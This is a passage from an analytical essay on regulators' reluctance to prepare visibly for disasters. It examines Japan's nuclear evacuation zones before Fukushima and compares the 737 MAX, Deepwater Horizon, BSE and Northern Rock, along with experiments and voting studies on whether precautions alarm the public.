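The commission took up the international standards again in December 2010, and this time the power companies objected. Japan Press Weekly's *Electric companies opposed stronger anti-disaster measures at nuclear plants* (2012) summarises statements their federation made in January and February 2011. The companies expected the inner zone to damage the local economy and make residents anxious about the government's existing precautions. They also said that towns in the outer zone might ask the state for subsidies, and that the government would find it hard to refuse if the zone included cities.

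The argument about subsidies helps explain NISA's earlier remark about financial support. A 30 km zone has nine times the area of a 10 km zone, so it would include many more towns, and each could claim that the government had officially recognised it as at risk. The companies and NISA may therefore have feared the towns' demands for money as much as the residents' anxiety.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. At 9:23 that evening the government ordered people within 3 km to leave. It extended the order to 20 km the next day, and on 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors. It later evacuated some places beyond 20 km because of ground contamination. NISA had not wanted communities to think about moving the offsite centre, which did not function as planned during the accident. According to the International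 House of Japan's *Introduction* (2026), 160,000 people were displaced at the peak.

The plan for potassium iodide failed for a different reason. Towns near the plant had tablets but were supposed to wait for instructions from higher authorities, which did not come in time for most residents. On 15 March the town of Miharu, further inland, stopped waiting and told its residents to take the drug.

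Asahi argues that with the new zones in place, everyone within 30 km would have been told to leave or shelter on the first day and could have taken iodine. This is too optimistic, because the international scheme calls for immediate evacuation only in the inner zone. Further out, it relies on measurements, which are hard to take after an earthquake. Japan would also have needed action levels, which it lacked, and several years of drills. Still, officials beyond 10 km would have had some plan to start from. Under the old guideline, they had been told that nobody outside the zone would need protection even in an inconceivable disaster.

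### Fear, confidence and money

NISA's letter, which it did not expect the public to read, is among the clearest written statements of the implied-risk objection by any safety regulator. Hirose made the same point at lunch, if Kusumi remembered his remark correctly. The remark also suggests that an accident makes preparing easier only for a while. By 2006, almost seven years after the JCO accident, people had calmed down, and Hirose saw that as a reason to leave the subject alone.

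But a regulator can give a reason that is not its main one. NISA could cite public anxiety in writing to another agency, while it was perhaps easier to admit among colleagues that it wanted to avoid trouble with governors and mayors. The two motives overlap, because alarmed voters make a mayor harder to work with. They still have different remedies, since better public information might deal with the alarm but would not stop a town from asking for money.

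NISA's handling of terrorism is a useful comparison because residents could not have known about it. After September 2001, the NRC secretly ordered American plants to prepare for explosions or fires that destroyed large parts of the site, and to have ways to keep cooling the reactor core and the spent fuel. NISA officials learned a little about the American work on aircraft attacks during visits in 2006 and 2008. One of them recalled that the Americans allowed no notes or recordings on the second visit. By January 2011, NISA had only a plan to consider regulation step by step.

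NISA officials told the Investigation Committee that they delayed because they had too few people, thought terrorism less likely in Japan, and first needed a system for handling secret information. Nils Diaz, a former NRC chairman, said after the accident that such measures could have mitigated it. Confidence and short staffing can explain the delay, but fear of alarming the neighbours cannot, because NISA would have kept the measure secret. Confidence and short staffing probably also contributed to the dispute over the zones.

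NISA did support some emergency planning. After an earthquake in 2007 started a fire at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, it drafted guidance for a nuclear emergency that coincided with a natural disaster. This time other national agencies and local governments criticised the idea. In October 2010 NISA fell back on the existing arrangements, but on 8 March 2011, three days before the tsunami, it was still asking the Cabinet Office to take the matter up. NISA says the Cabinet Office refused, while the Cabinet Office says that the meeting was short and that it had suggested further consultation.

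If NISA feared what people would conclude from a wider zone, it might well have preferred to plan for earthquakes, since no one could be blamed for an earthquake. But NISA had also just seen from the fire that an earthquake could cause trouble at a nuclear plant, so it may simply have learned from the event. The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that NISA's officials never believed a serious emergency could happen.

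The explanation that officials honestly weighed the costs has the least support. NISA's reported objections include no estimate of what the zones would cost or how many people they might protect. The commission's point about action levels comes closer to weighing costs, but it was an argument for doing more work, and the commission postponed the inner zone instead.

### The parliamentary inquiry's explanation

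Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry, which reported in 2012. *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 ダイジェスト版*, a digest of the findings, traces the accident back to the years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and companies pursued nuclear power together as national policy. The inquiry concluded that this had produced regulatory capture. It also blamed a shared mindset, in which confidence turned into arrogance and officials who had spent their whole careers in one organisation put its interests before people's lives. They knew safety standards abroad were changing but put off acting.

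NISA's conduct in 2006 matches that description closely, but the evidence that companies caused it is weaker. Their known objections to the zones date from 2011, almost five years after NISA had made much the same points. If industry pressure had been the cause, company letters would probably have come first. Companies may have told NISA their views earlier in conversation, or NISA may have known what they wanted without being told. Neither possibility would count as capture under the strict definition without proof.

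Better evidence of industry influence comes from the early 1990s and concerns the commission rather than NISA. The commission was reviewing a rule that required reactors to survive a total loss of alternating-current power for only about 30 minutes. In 2011, the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi lost power for days. The commission's staff asked power companies to explain in writing why the 30-minute figure was not a problem. Kansai Electric replied that it could not firmly justify the figure. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, supplied a justification, and very similar reasoning appeared in the commission's 1993 report. The Investigation Committee called the request inappropriate for a regulatory body, but acknowledged that the commission might also have made its own assessment.

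The parliamentary inquiry was immediately criticised for blaming a national mindset. Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University who specialises in Japan, objected in 2012 that blaming culture lets the people who made the decisions escape responsibility. Events in 2006 support his objection. A senior NISA official told his director that the system was badly out of date, and the commission's staff had started a review without NISA's approval. They worked in the same culture as Hirose but reached the opposite conclusion, and Hirose decided the agency's position because he ran it.

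The digest also lists almost fifty years of one-party rule among the causes. The International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) found the same weaknesses in crisis management under both main parties, in 2011 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. This finding qualifies the inquiry's explanation but doesn't contradict it, because it concerns crisis response rather than reactor regulation.

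### The regulator that replaced NISA

The commission proposed both international zones in March 2012. That September, Japan abolished NISA and the commission and gave their work to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the industry ministry. The authority's *原子力災害対策指針の策定について* (2012), a working plan dated 26 September, put the zones first and left the procedures for taking iodine for later. According to the authority's *原子力災害対策指針の概要* (2013), an official outline, it adopted its new guideline on 31 October 2012, and prefectures and towns were to base their evacuation plans on the two zones.

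The authority took five weeks to settle a question its predecessors had spent most of 2006 on without changing the zones. Its independence from the ministry may have helped, but after three meltdowns people in Japan already knew that reactors could fail, so evacuation zones would not have revealed it.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority has continued to discuss emergency planning in public, much like the discussion NISA had tried to prevent. In the summer of 2025 the authority asked for comments on new rules for sheltering indoors, and its *原子力災害対策指針の改正案に対する意見公募の結果について* (2025) records 103 comments.

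The evidence on the authority's independence from the industry and the ministry is more mixed. In 2023 Japan moved the legal limit on reactors' working lives from the authority's statute to one that the industry ministry administers. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the accompanying safety rules. But in November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under its post-accident standards. Neither decision concerned emergency zones. The authority has not yet had to propose a wider zone to a public that had stopped worrying about reactors, as the commission did in 2006.

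## Inquiries into aviation, offshore oil, food safety and banking

People feared radiation long before any power reactor melted down, so nuclear regulators may worry more than other regulators do about alarming the public. Official inquiries in four other industries help test this. Each examined a regulator that had some warning of a danger and did too little about it, but only the British inquiry into "mad cow" disease found that fear of a public scare had shaped official policy.

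### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs and can ground aircraft it considers unsafe. In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to software called MCAS, which kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed in 2016 that Boeing could leave it out of their manual.

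In December 2018 the FAA estimated what would happen if Boeing never changed the software. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's lifetime, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly when MCAS misfired. The fleet's lifetime is 30 years according to the committee and about 45 according to Good Morning America, so the prediction amounts to one crash every two or three years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

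The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because most of the predicted crashes were far in the future, when the fleet would be much larger. In March 2019 there were 387 of the aircraft, about 8% of the eventual number. If the risk is proportional to fleet size, one crash every two years becomes one every 25 years at that size, and the chance of a crash in the seven months before the expected fix was about 2%. The FAA had also sent airlines an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, and an official could honestly have believed this was enough.

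The worst error was probably the assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would react wrongly to the fault. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react to it, long enough to lose a real aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in 4 seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. If one pilot in ten had reacted wrongly, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 20%.

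Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that nothing the agency learned after the first crash had seriously concerned him, because the design relied on pilots to step in. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had called the crash a "one-off" in a briefing to two congressmen. This looks like sincere overconfidence. Bahrami also said he did not know the details of the risk estimate, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about it, so it is unclear whether the people who could have grounded the aircraft had seen its figure of 15 crashes.

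The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture. Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual, and the FAA had agreed. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read written material about the revised software. The FAA agreed to evaluate this but warned Boeing that it was proceeding at its own risk. These requests are good evidence that Boeing influenced training, but the evidence that its influence kept the aircraft flying is weaker. Bahrami had worked for the industry's trade association from 2013 to 2017, but he played no part in certifying the MAX. He didn't recall discussing the aircraft with Boeing between the crashes, although emails show that a Boeing vice-president arranged a call with him about Lion Air.

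The emergency directive comes closest to the implied-risk objection. A draft named MCAS, but the FAA removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency later in 2019, said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to focus on a procedure they already knew. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that pilots needed to understand MCAS to recognise its failure, because the warning signs differed from those the procedure described. Naming the software would also have drawn attention to the FAA's decision to keep it out of the manual, so avoiding blame is a plausible motive, though the committee quotes no document that confirms it.

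The FAA left out the name MCAS, but Boeing described the software to its customers three days later, on 10 November 2018, and newspapers were reporting on it within 48 hours. Pilots were furious that nobody had told them. Airlines still kept flying the MAX for another four months, so anyone at the FAA who had feared that naming the software would ground the aircraft was wrong.

### Oil spill plans that could not work

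The conflict of interest was clearer at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in 2011 that MMS had always had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said revenue had consistently taken priority over safety (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

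The commission also thought the agency was too weak for its job. KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) quotes Graham saying that regulators lacked the expertise to enforce the rules effectively. The agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. MMS might still have favoured revenue if it had had more money and better engineers, but without them it could not have checked the companies' work properly even if it had wanted to.

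After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required oil companies to write plans for the worst spill they might cause. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which MMS approved, listed walruses and sea otters among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died several years earlier. According to the plan, ships could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. During BP's 2010 spill in the Gulf, skimming vessels collected about 3% of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels in almost three months, which is less than a third of the plan's figure for a single day.

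The sociologist Lee Clarke had already described plans like this in *Mission Improbable* (1999), where he called them "fantasy documents". He argued that organisations produce them when they must persuade others that they can control a disaster they have never handled. In his account, the planners therefore treat the disaster as a bigger version of something they do know, such as cleaning up a small spill in a harbour, and the resulting plan looks technical enough to satisfy regulators and the public.

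Clarke's own example was the *Exxon Valdez*. The oil companies' consortium in Alaska had a plan to recover much of the oil from a 200,000-barrel spill, although nobody had ever managed this on open water. The consortium promised in the plan to respond within about five hours, but the barge with the equipment took more than twelve. Clarke also studied the power company's evacuation plan for Shoreham.

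According to Clarke, planners often believe their own documents, so a symbolic plan does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. A plan is easy to call a fantasy after it has failed, so it is fairer to ask beforehand whether anyone has ever achieved what it promises, a test that BP's plan would have failed.

BP's plan also fits poorly with the implied-risk objection. It openly allowed for an exploratory well leaking 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the actual rate, so neither the company nor MMS had hidden the possibility of an enormous spill. The plan's false reassurance was its claim that ships could deal with one. A symbolic plan can therefore avoid alarming people while admitting that an accident could happen, as long as nobody checks its figures.

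A shortage of staff and a wish to keep revenue flowing could explain MMS's approval. Overconfidence probably contributed too, since President Obama said 18 days before the explosion that modern oil rigs generally do not cause spills. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission concluded that neither industry nor government was adequately prepared for the risks of deepwater drilling.

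### Mad cow disease and the policy of reassurance

In 1986, British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, which became known as BSE, or "mad cow disease". The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after the interests of farmers and the food industry, but also shared responsibility for food safety. That December, one of its scientists warned colleagues that the disease could damage exports and might have implications for people. He recommended keeping the matter low-key while the evidence was inconclusive. The ministry restricted information about the disease for the first half of 1987.

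The British government then took sensible precautions. In 1988 it banned the cattle feed that was spreading BSE, and in 1989 it banned the most dangerous parts of the animal, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. A group of scientific advisers had said that the risk to people was remote, but that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. Ministers repeated that the risk was remote much more often than they repeated the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

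In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in 2000. According to Just Food, he criticised the previous government and its officials for not being open about the possible danger to people. The inquiry concluded that "a consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare" had shaped how officials communicated about risk.

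This is the implied-risk objection, and an inquiry with access to the ministry's files attributed it to many officials, including medical ones. But the inquiry found that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, so they thought a scare would be irrational. Their overconfidence probably strengthened their fear of causing alarm.

The inquiry also rejected the most obvious explanation, that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense. The ministry had a dual mandate and its officials played down the risk, but the judge who examined the evidence did not think that the mandate had simply caused them to do so. Commercial interests were still relevant, since the early records show concern for exports.

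The ministry banned the offal despite its fear of a scare, but the inquiry found that ministers had presented the ban in a way that understated its importance for public health. Slaughterhouse workers and meat inspectors heard the same reassurance as everyone else, so they had little reason to think that a missed piece of spinal cord could kill someone. In 1995 surprise inspections found slaughterhouses breaking the rules, and some carcasses still had spinal cord attached. When an agency takes a precaution but tells people it hardly matters, they may carry it out badly.

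Officials were right that the news could do great economic damage. The European Union banned British beef exports within a week of the 1996 announcement. But people were reacting to deaths and to years of official assurances that beef was safe, so we cannot infer from their reaction how they would have taken a frank statement of uncertainty in 1989.

### Banks, where alarm can cause the disaster

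Public fear can cause a bank to fail, whereas it cannot cause a reactor meltdown or BSE in cattle. Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank may fail if too many customers want their money back at once. Officials planning for the collapse of a particular bank therefore have a good reason to keep quiet about it. The economic models of bank supervisors discussed earlier start from the same problem.

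Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When it could no longer borrow enough this way in 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funding, which set off a run on the bank. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* calls it the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee mainly blamed the bank's directors for a reckless business model, but also criticised the Financial Services Authority, which supervised the bank.

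Customers had good reason to queue. British deposit insurance then covered all of the first £2,000, 90% of the next £33,000, and nothing above that. Someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300, and someone with £100,000 could lose more than two thirds of it. The run ended only after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

The authorities had known for some time that they were not ready for a major bank failure, and had apparently tested for weaknesses without doing much to fix them. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said the Treasury's inability to deal with such a failure had been evident in 2004, but "nothing much was done", according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) reports that his committee wanted the Treasury to act quickly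 on weaknesses found in future exercises.

Secrecy is a poor excuse for this failure. There is a case for it when lending to a named bank or discussing its sale, but Britain needed changes to its general rules, namely better deposit insurance and a special legal procedure for winding up a failing bank. A law providing both would have applied to every bank and implied nothing about Northern Rock, so the government could have introduced it in 2005 with little risk of a run.

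A simpler explanation is that few people expected a crisis. The BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* describes the Treasury's mistake as one that banks and regulators made all over the world. After years of prosperity, they had come to believe that stability was normal. The article also reports that MPs later criticised the government's public register of national risks for leaving out a financial meltdown, though it included pandemic flu. Fear of causing alarm might explain that omission, but the MPs also found that the authorities were holding too few crisis exercises. Officials can hold those in private, so overconfidence or low priority explains both complaints better.

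The US Treasury did prepare in secret. In April 2008 two of its officials wrote a plan, known as "break the glass", for spending up to $500 billion on banks' troubled mortgage assets. Publishing it that spring could have convinced investors that the banks were about to fail. But members of Congress first saw a version of the plan that September, during a panic, and the House of Representatives initially voted it down. Stock markets plunged the same day. Secret planning may have avoided an early panic but led to a worse reception when the plan was needed.

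### Where preparing became routine

Airlines tell passengers before every flight what to do in an emergency, and passengers don't seem to take this as a sign that the aircraft is about to crash. American rules require the briefing on all airline flights but require life vests only on routes that go more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Other flights over water must carry some kind of flotation device, such as a seat cushion.

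Airline passengers may not learn much from the safety briefing. When an airliner came down in the Hudson River in 2009, all 155 people on board survived, but investigators found that most passengers had not watched the briefing. Among people who have taken many uneventful flights, inattention seems a bigger problem than alarm. But people too frightened to fly never hear the briefing, so passengers are not a fair sample of the public.

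Large banks are a harder test, because fear can damage them. After the 2008 crisis, American law required them to write "living wills", plans for winding themselves up without a public rescue, and to publish a summary. In April 2016 the regulators announced that the plans of five of the country's eight largest banks were not credible. In 2022 the Bank of England published its assessment of eight British banks and reported shortcomings at three. Neither announcement caused a run. Both came in fairly calm periods with good deposit insurance, so they do not prove that regulators could safely say the same during a crisis.

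The plans have a mixed record. In March 2023 the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble, and the Bank of England used legal powers created after Northern Rock failed to sell it over a weekend. The same month, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse but chose not to use it because they feared it would spread the crisis. Instead, they used emergency legislation to arrange a takeover by a rival bank. A plan that officials are afraid to use may still give them leverage in negotiations, but it has not served its intended purpose.

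In both counterexamples, a rule covers a whole class of companies, which fits the theory that uniform measures reveal little. A recent disaster helped get living wills adopted, but recent disasters can't explain why airlines still give safety briefings after long periods without a crash. The briefings also didn't depend on separating promotion from regulation, because the FAA required them for decades while it had a legal duty to promote aviation.

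A uniform rule is not enough, though. Oil companies also had to write spill plans under a law that followed a disaster, yet plans for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there. Unlike MMS, the American bank regulators examined the plans critically, published their verdicts and could restrict a bank that failed to improve. The rule made preparing less alarming, but it took outside scrutiny to make a symbolic plan risky for the company.

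### Has splitting the agencies worked?

The evidence from aviation is the most discouraging. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote air commerce. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX two decades later, it no longer had that duty but still relied on Boeing's engineers and data.

The North Sea offers a more encouraging example. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, when the British energy department both encouraged production and oversaw safety. After a public inquiry, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991. Serious leaks of oil and gas became much less common over the next two decades. But companies also had to start writing a detailed safety case for each installation, showing how they would control its major hazards, and nobody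 can say how much of the improvement came from the change of regulator.

The American government eventually gave MMS's leasing, safety and revenue work to separate offices. ENR reported that Graham and his co-chairman thought the initial separation did not go far enough because the new divisions still answered to the same senior official. Carrigan's doubts about the diagnosis apply here too, since separating the revenue collectors does not give the safety inspectors more expertise. The government also began requiring companies to show that they had equipment for containing a deepwater blowout, which probably improved preparedness more than the reorganisation did.

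In Britain, a new Food Standards Agency took over responsibility for food safety in 2000. It promised never again to withhold vital information about food risks, and its board planned to discuss the BSE inquiry at a public meeting, according to Just Food. The government soon faced a test of this openness, when scientists suspected that BSE might have spread to sheep. Officials had played down a much smaller precaution in 1989, but in September 2001 the government published a contingency plan that included, at worst, killing the country's entire flock of about 40 million sheep.

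But the plan came from the new environment and farming department, which had replaced the agriculture ministry and still represented farmers. The BSE scandal may therefore explain the change better than the new agency does. In 2010 ministers moved some of the agency's responsibilities to other departments, and after the 2013 horsemeat scandal the National Audit Office found that this split had caused confusion.

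Japan's nuclear regulator also became independent just after a disaster, so the same doubt applies there. Governments usually split an agency when the public is angry, the budget is rising and officials fear being blamed next. Any of these could improve preparation for a few years even if the split itself had no effect.

A split between regulating an industry and promoting it may not last. The Financial Services Authority had to consider the competitiveness of the City of London when it regulated banks. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2012, after the financial crisis, when it replaced the authority with new regulators. In 2023 Parliament gave those regulators a secondary objective of promoting growth and international competitiveness.

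## Does the public punish visible preparation? Experiments, surveys and election returns

The officials who feared a scare over reactors or beef expected visible precautions to make people feel less safe, and they expected frightened people to turn against the industry or the government. Researchers can test both predictions. Experiments on mobile-phone masts suggest that precautions can worry people. There is much less evidence that people then punish anyone, and most of the relevant research concerns floods and storms rather than hazardous industries.

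### Precautions for mobile-phone masts

In the early 2000s, many Europeans worried that radio waves from mobile phones and masts might harm their health. The evidence did not show harm, but scientists could not rule it out. Some governments hoped that precautions would calm people. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions have that effect.

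The 246 participants, students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria, read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields that phones and masts give off. Everyone read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. One group read nothing about further protection. The others each read about one precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or a Swiss decision to make the limits ten times stricter where people spend a lot of time. Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

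People who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, and which precaution they had read about made little difference, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance for the advice to keep exposure low. Judging by the published statistics, the precautions explained about 5% of the variation in people's answers. If all three had the same effect, they raised the average by about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

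Half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the current protection was enough. This made no measurable difference to how threatened they felt. Wiedemann and Schütz suspected that the sentence was too weak, and everyone had already read that there was a debate about the risks. Still, the result is awkward for officials who take a precaution but keep quiet about their doubts, as the British government did over BSE, because it was the precaution that worried people in this experiment.

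A smaller experiment with 84 people tested a different precaution, giving residents a say in where masts go. Participants who read that many local authorities wanted this trusted the protection of public health less than the others did, again by about half a standard deviation. They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Giving residents a say does not itself protect anyone from radio waves, so this experiment is only loosely relevant to sirens or tablets.

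The wording of the texts may have contributed to both results. In one version, the commission called the limits adequate but "nevertheless" recommended keeping exposure low, and readers might reasonably have wondered why more precaution was needed. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a precaution from the effect of a mixed message. But a regulator that licenses a reactor as safe and then hands out iodine tablets sends a similar message, so this flaw also makes the experiments more realistic.

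*The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar experiment with 639 people at two Swiss universities. Precautions again increased concern and did not increase trust. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) tested 3,902 students in nine countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. The effect was weaker and varied by country, but precautions still did not reassure people.

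Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tested wording meant to keep precautionary messages from raising perceived risk. They removed the apparent contradiction from some messages, and in others they explained how well the precautions worked. This time the ordinary messages did not raise perceived risk, so the original finding failed to replicate. Removing the contradiction had no effect, but explaining how well the precautions worked made people think the radio waves were more dangerous for anyone who did not take precautions.

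That last result suggests that "how threatened do you feel?" is too simple a question, because the answer depends on whether people imagine themselves with or without the protection. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a study of Germany and Greece, makes this point through a comparison with sexually transmitted disease, where people's sense of risk depends heavily on whether they use condoms. Similarly, a family with potassium iodide at home might consider the local reactor more dangerous than before and also feel safer living near it. A survey that asked only how dangerous the reactor is would not detect that the family feels safer.

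Later experiments also suggest that precautionary advice increases worry mainly among people who are not anxious by temperament. This loosely fits the theory that people who already suspect a danger learn little from a precaution, although anxious people are not necessarily suspicious of phone masts.

### From a mast to a reactor

Phone masts are a useful comparison because the government licenses the industry that runs them. But the precautions in these experiments reduce everyday exposure, so they are prevention rather than preparedness. At a nuclear plant, the closest equivalent would be a stricter limit on routine emissions, whereas iodine tablets and evacuation maps are for an accident that may never happen.

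People also start with different beliefs about masts and reactors. Someone who thinks masts are probably harmless may already be sure that a reactor could melt down, and would then learn little from a precaution against a meltdown. The experiments may overstate how much people near a reactor would learn from tablets. But tablets could still change those people's view of how likely a meltdown is, and since many of them dread radiation, even a small change might matter to them.

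The participants were mostly students who read a few sentences and answered at once. They were not reacting to a real mast near their homes, and the researchers did not ask whether they would sign a petition or vote against a mayor. A packet of tablets stays in the house for years, so people might stay worried or learn to ignore it, as they do with airline safety briefings.

Programmes that give potassium iodide to households come closer to the case regulators worried about. In 2014 Switzerland extended home delivery of the tablets from 20 km around its reactors to 50 km, an area that includes more than half the population. Ontario has delivered tablets to homes within 10 km of its plants since 2015. Belgium offers them free in pharmacies nationwide. In France, people near a plant receive a letter and collect their tablets from a pharmacy, and about half of those eligible did so in the 2016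 campaign. Some American states give tablets to residents who come for them.

These programmes show that a country can put the drug in people's homes and keep its reactors running. They are weaker evidence about fear, because a French family that never collected its tablets may have felt safe, distrusted the drug or not got round to it. We can't infer the tablets' effect from Swiss votes on nuclear power either, because Fukushima, energy prices and party politics all affected the results. In November 2016, two years after the wider Swiss delivery, 54% of voters rejected a plan to close the country's reactors faster. Six months later, 58% approved an energy law that banned new ones.

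A false alarm in Ontario shows how easily one could confuse cause and effect. In January 2020, officials mistakenly sent an emergency alert about the Pickering nuclear plant to phones across the province. Over the next few days, people ordered tens of thousands of packets of potassium iodide tablets, compared with a few hundred at most in a normal month. These people wanted tablets because they were already alarmed. A survey might well find that people with tablets are more worried than people without them, but that would not show that the tablets had worried them. To find out whether tablets cause worry, researchers would need to question people before and after a delivery, both in places that received tablets and in similar places that did not.

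### What American voters have rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for political consequences in real votes, using American counties' presidential election returns from 1988 to 2004 and federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, so it covered a good deal of prevention too. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as regular flooding or consistent Republican voting, could not produce the result by themselves.

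The president's party gained about 0.0045 percentage points in a county for each 1% increase in relief. Relief varies greatly, however, and an increase from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 points. Doubling relief gained it about 0.3 points at most. Healy and Malhotra calculated that a 1% increase in relief over four years cost about $122 million nationally and gained about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote.

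The estimated effect of preparedness spending on support for the president's party was slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The imprecision matters because the implied-risk objection predicts a loss of support, not just a failure to gain it. Within the margin of error, an increase from $1 to $10 per person could have lowered the party's support by as much as 0.6 points or raised it by as much as 0.1. The election returns therefore make a large penalty unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

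Voters also rewarded relief only when individuals received it as direct payments. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes. So voters may respond mainly to whether they receive money themselves, rather than to whether the government acts before or after a disaster. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward protection they received personally. Potassium iodide is one of the few safety measures that people can receive personally.

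Healy and Malhotra's best-known estimate is that a dollar of preparedness spending saves about $15. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Disasters caused about $47 billion of damage per cycle, so spending an extra 1%, or $6.7 million, would have prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra also counted savings in later cycles, reducing them by about a third each cycle for interest and wear. This brought the total to about $15.

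The margin of error on the 0.105% alone would allow a total from about $3 to $27, rather than exactly $15. The $15 is also an average, and the next project would probably save less if governments do the most urgent ones first. Healy and Malhotra found no separate effect from spending on emergency response, such as training, so the figure probably reflects flood control more than drills. It is a poor guide to the value of sirens or tablets, which protect people rather than buildings and crops.

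Project Impact, a more visible FEMA programme, may have won votes. In the late 1990s, it gave each of 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. FEMA had chosen the communities, so some other feature of them may explain the difference. Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if visible preparation lost votes.

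Public interest in preparing can also fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Hirose, the head of Japan's nuclear regulator, described a similar change after the JCO accident.

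There is also some evidence of a real electoral penalty. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini report that members of Congress whose districts had suffered a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation and tended to do worse at the following elections. Most of the change came from members with safe seats, who could most easily lose votes and still win. But environmental regulation divides the American parties and costs companies money, so voters may have objected to the regulation rather than to any suggestion of danger.

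### What people tell researchers

Surveys give a more favourable picture of public opinion. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, which appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, draws on surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. The researchers defined prevention as spending before a disaster and relief as spending after one, and they warned respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes. In 2021, 69% wanted to put prevention first and 20% relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

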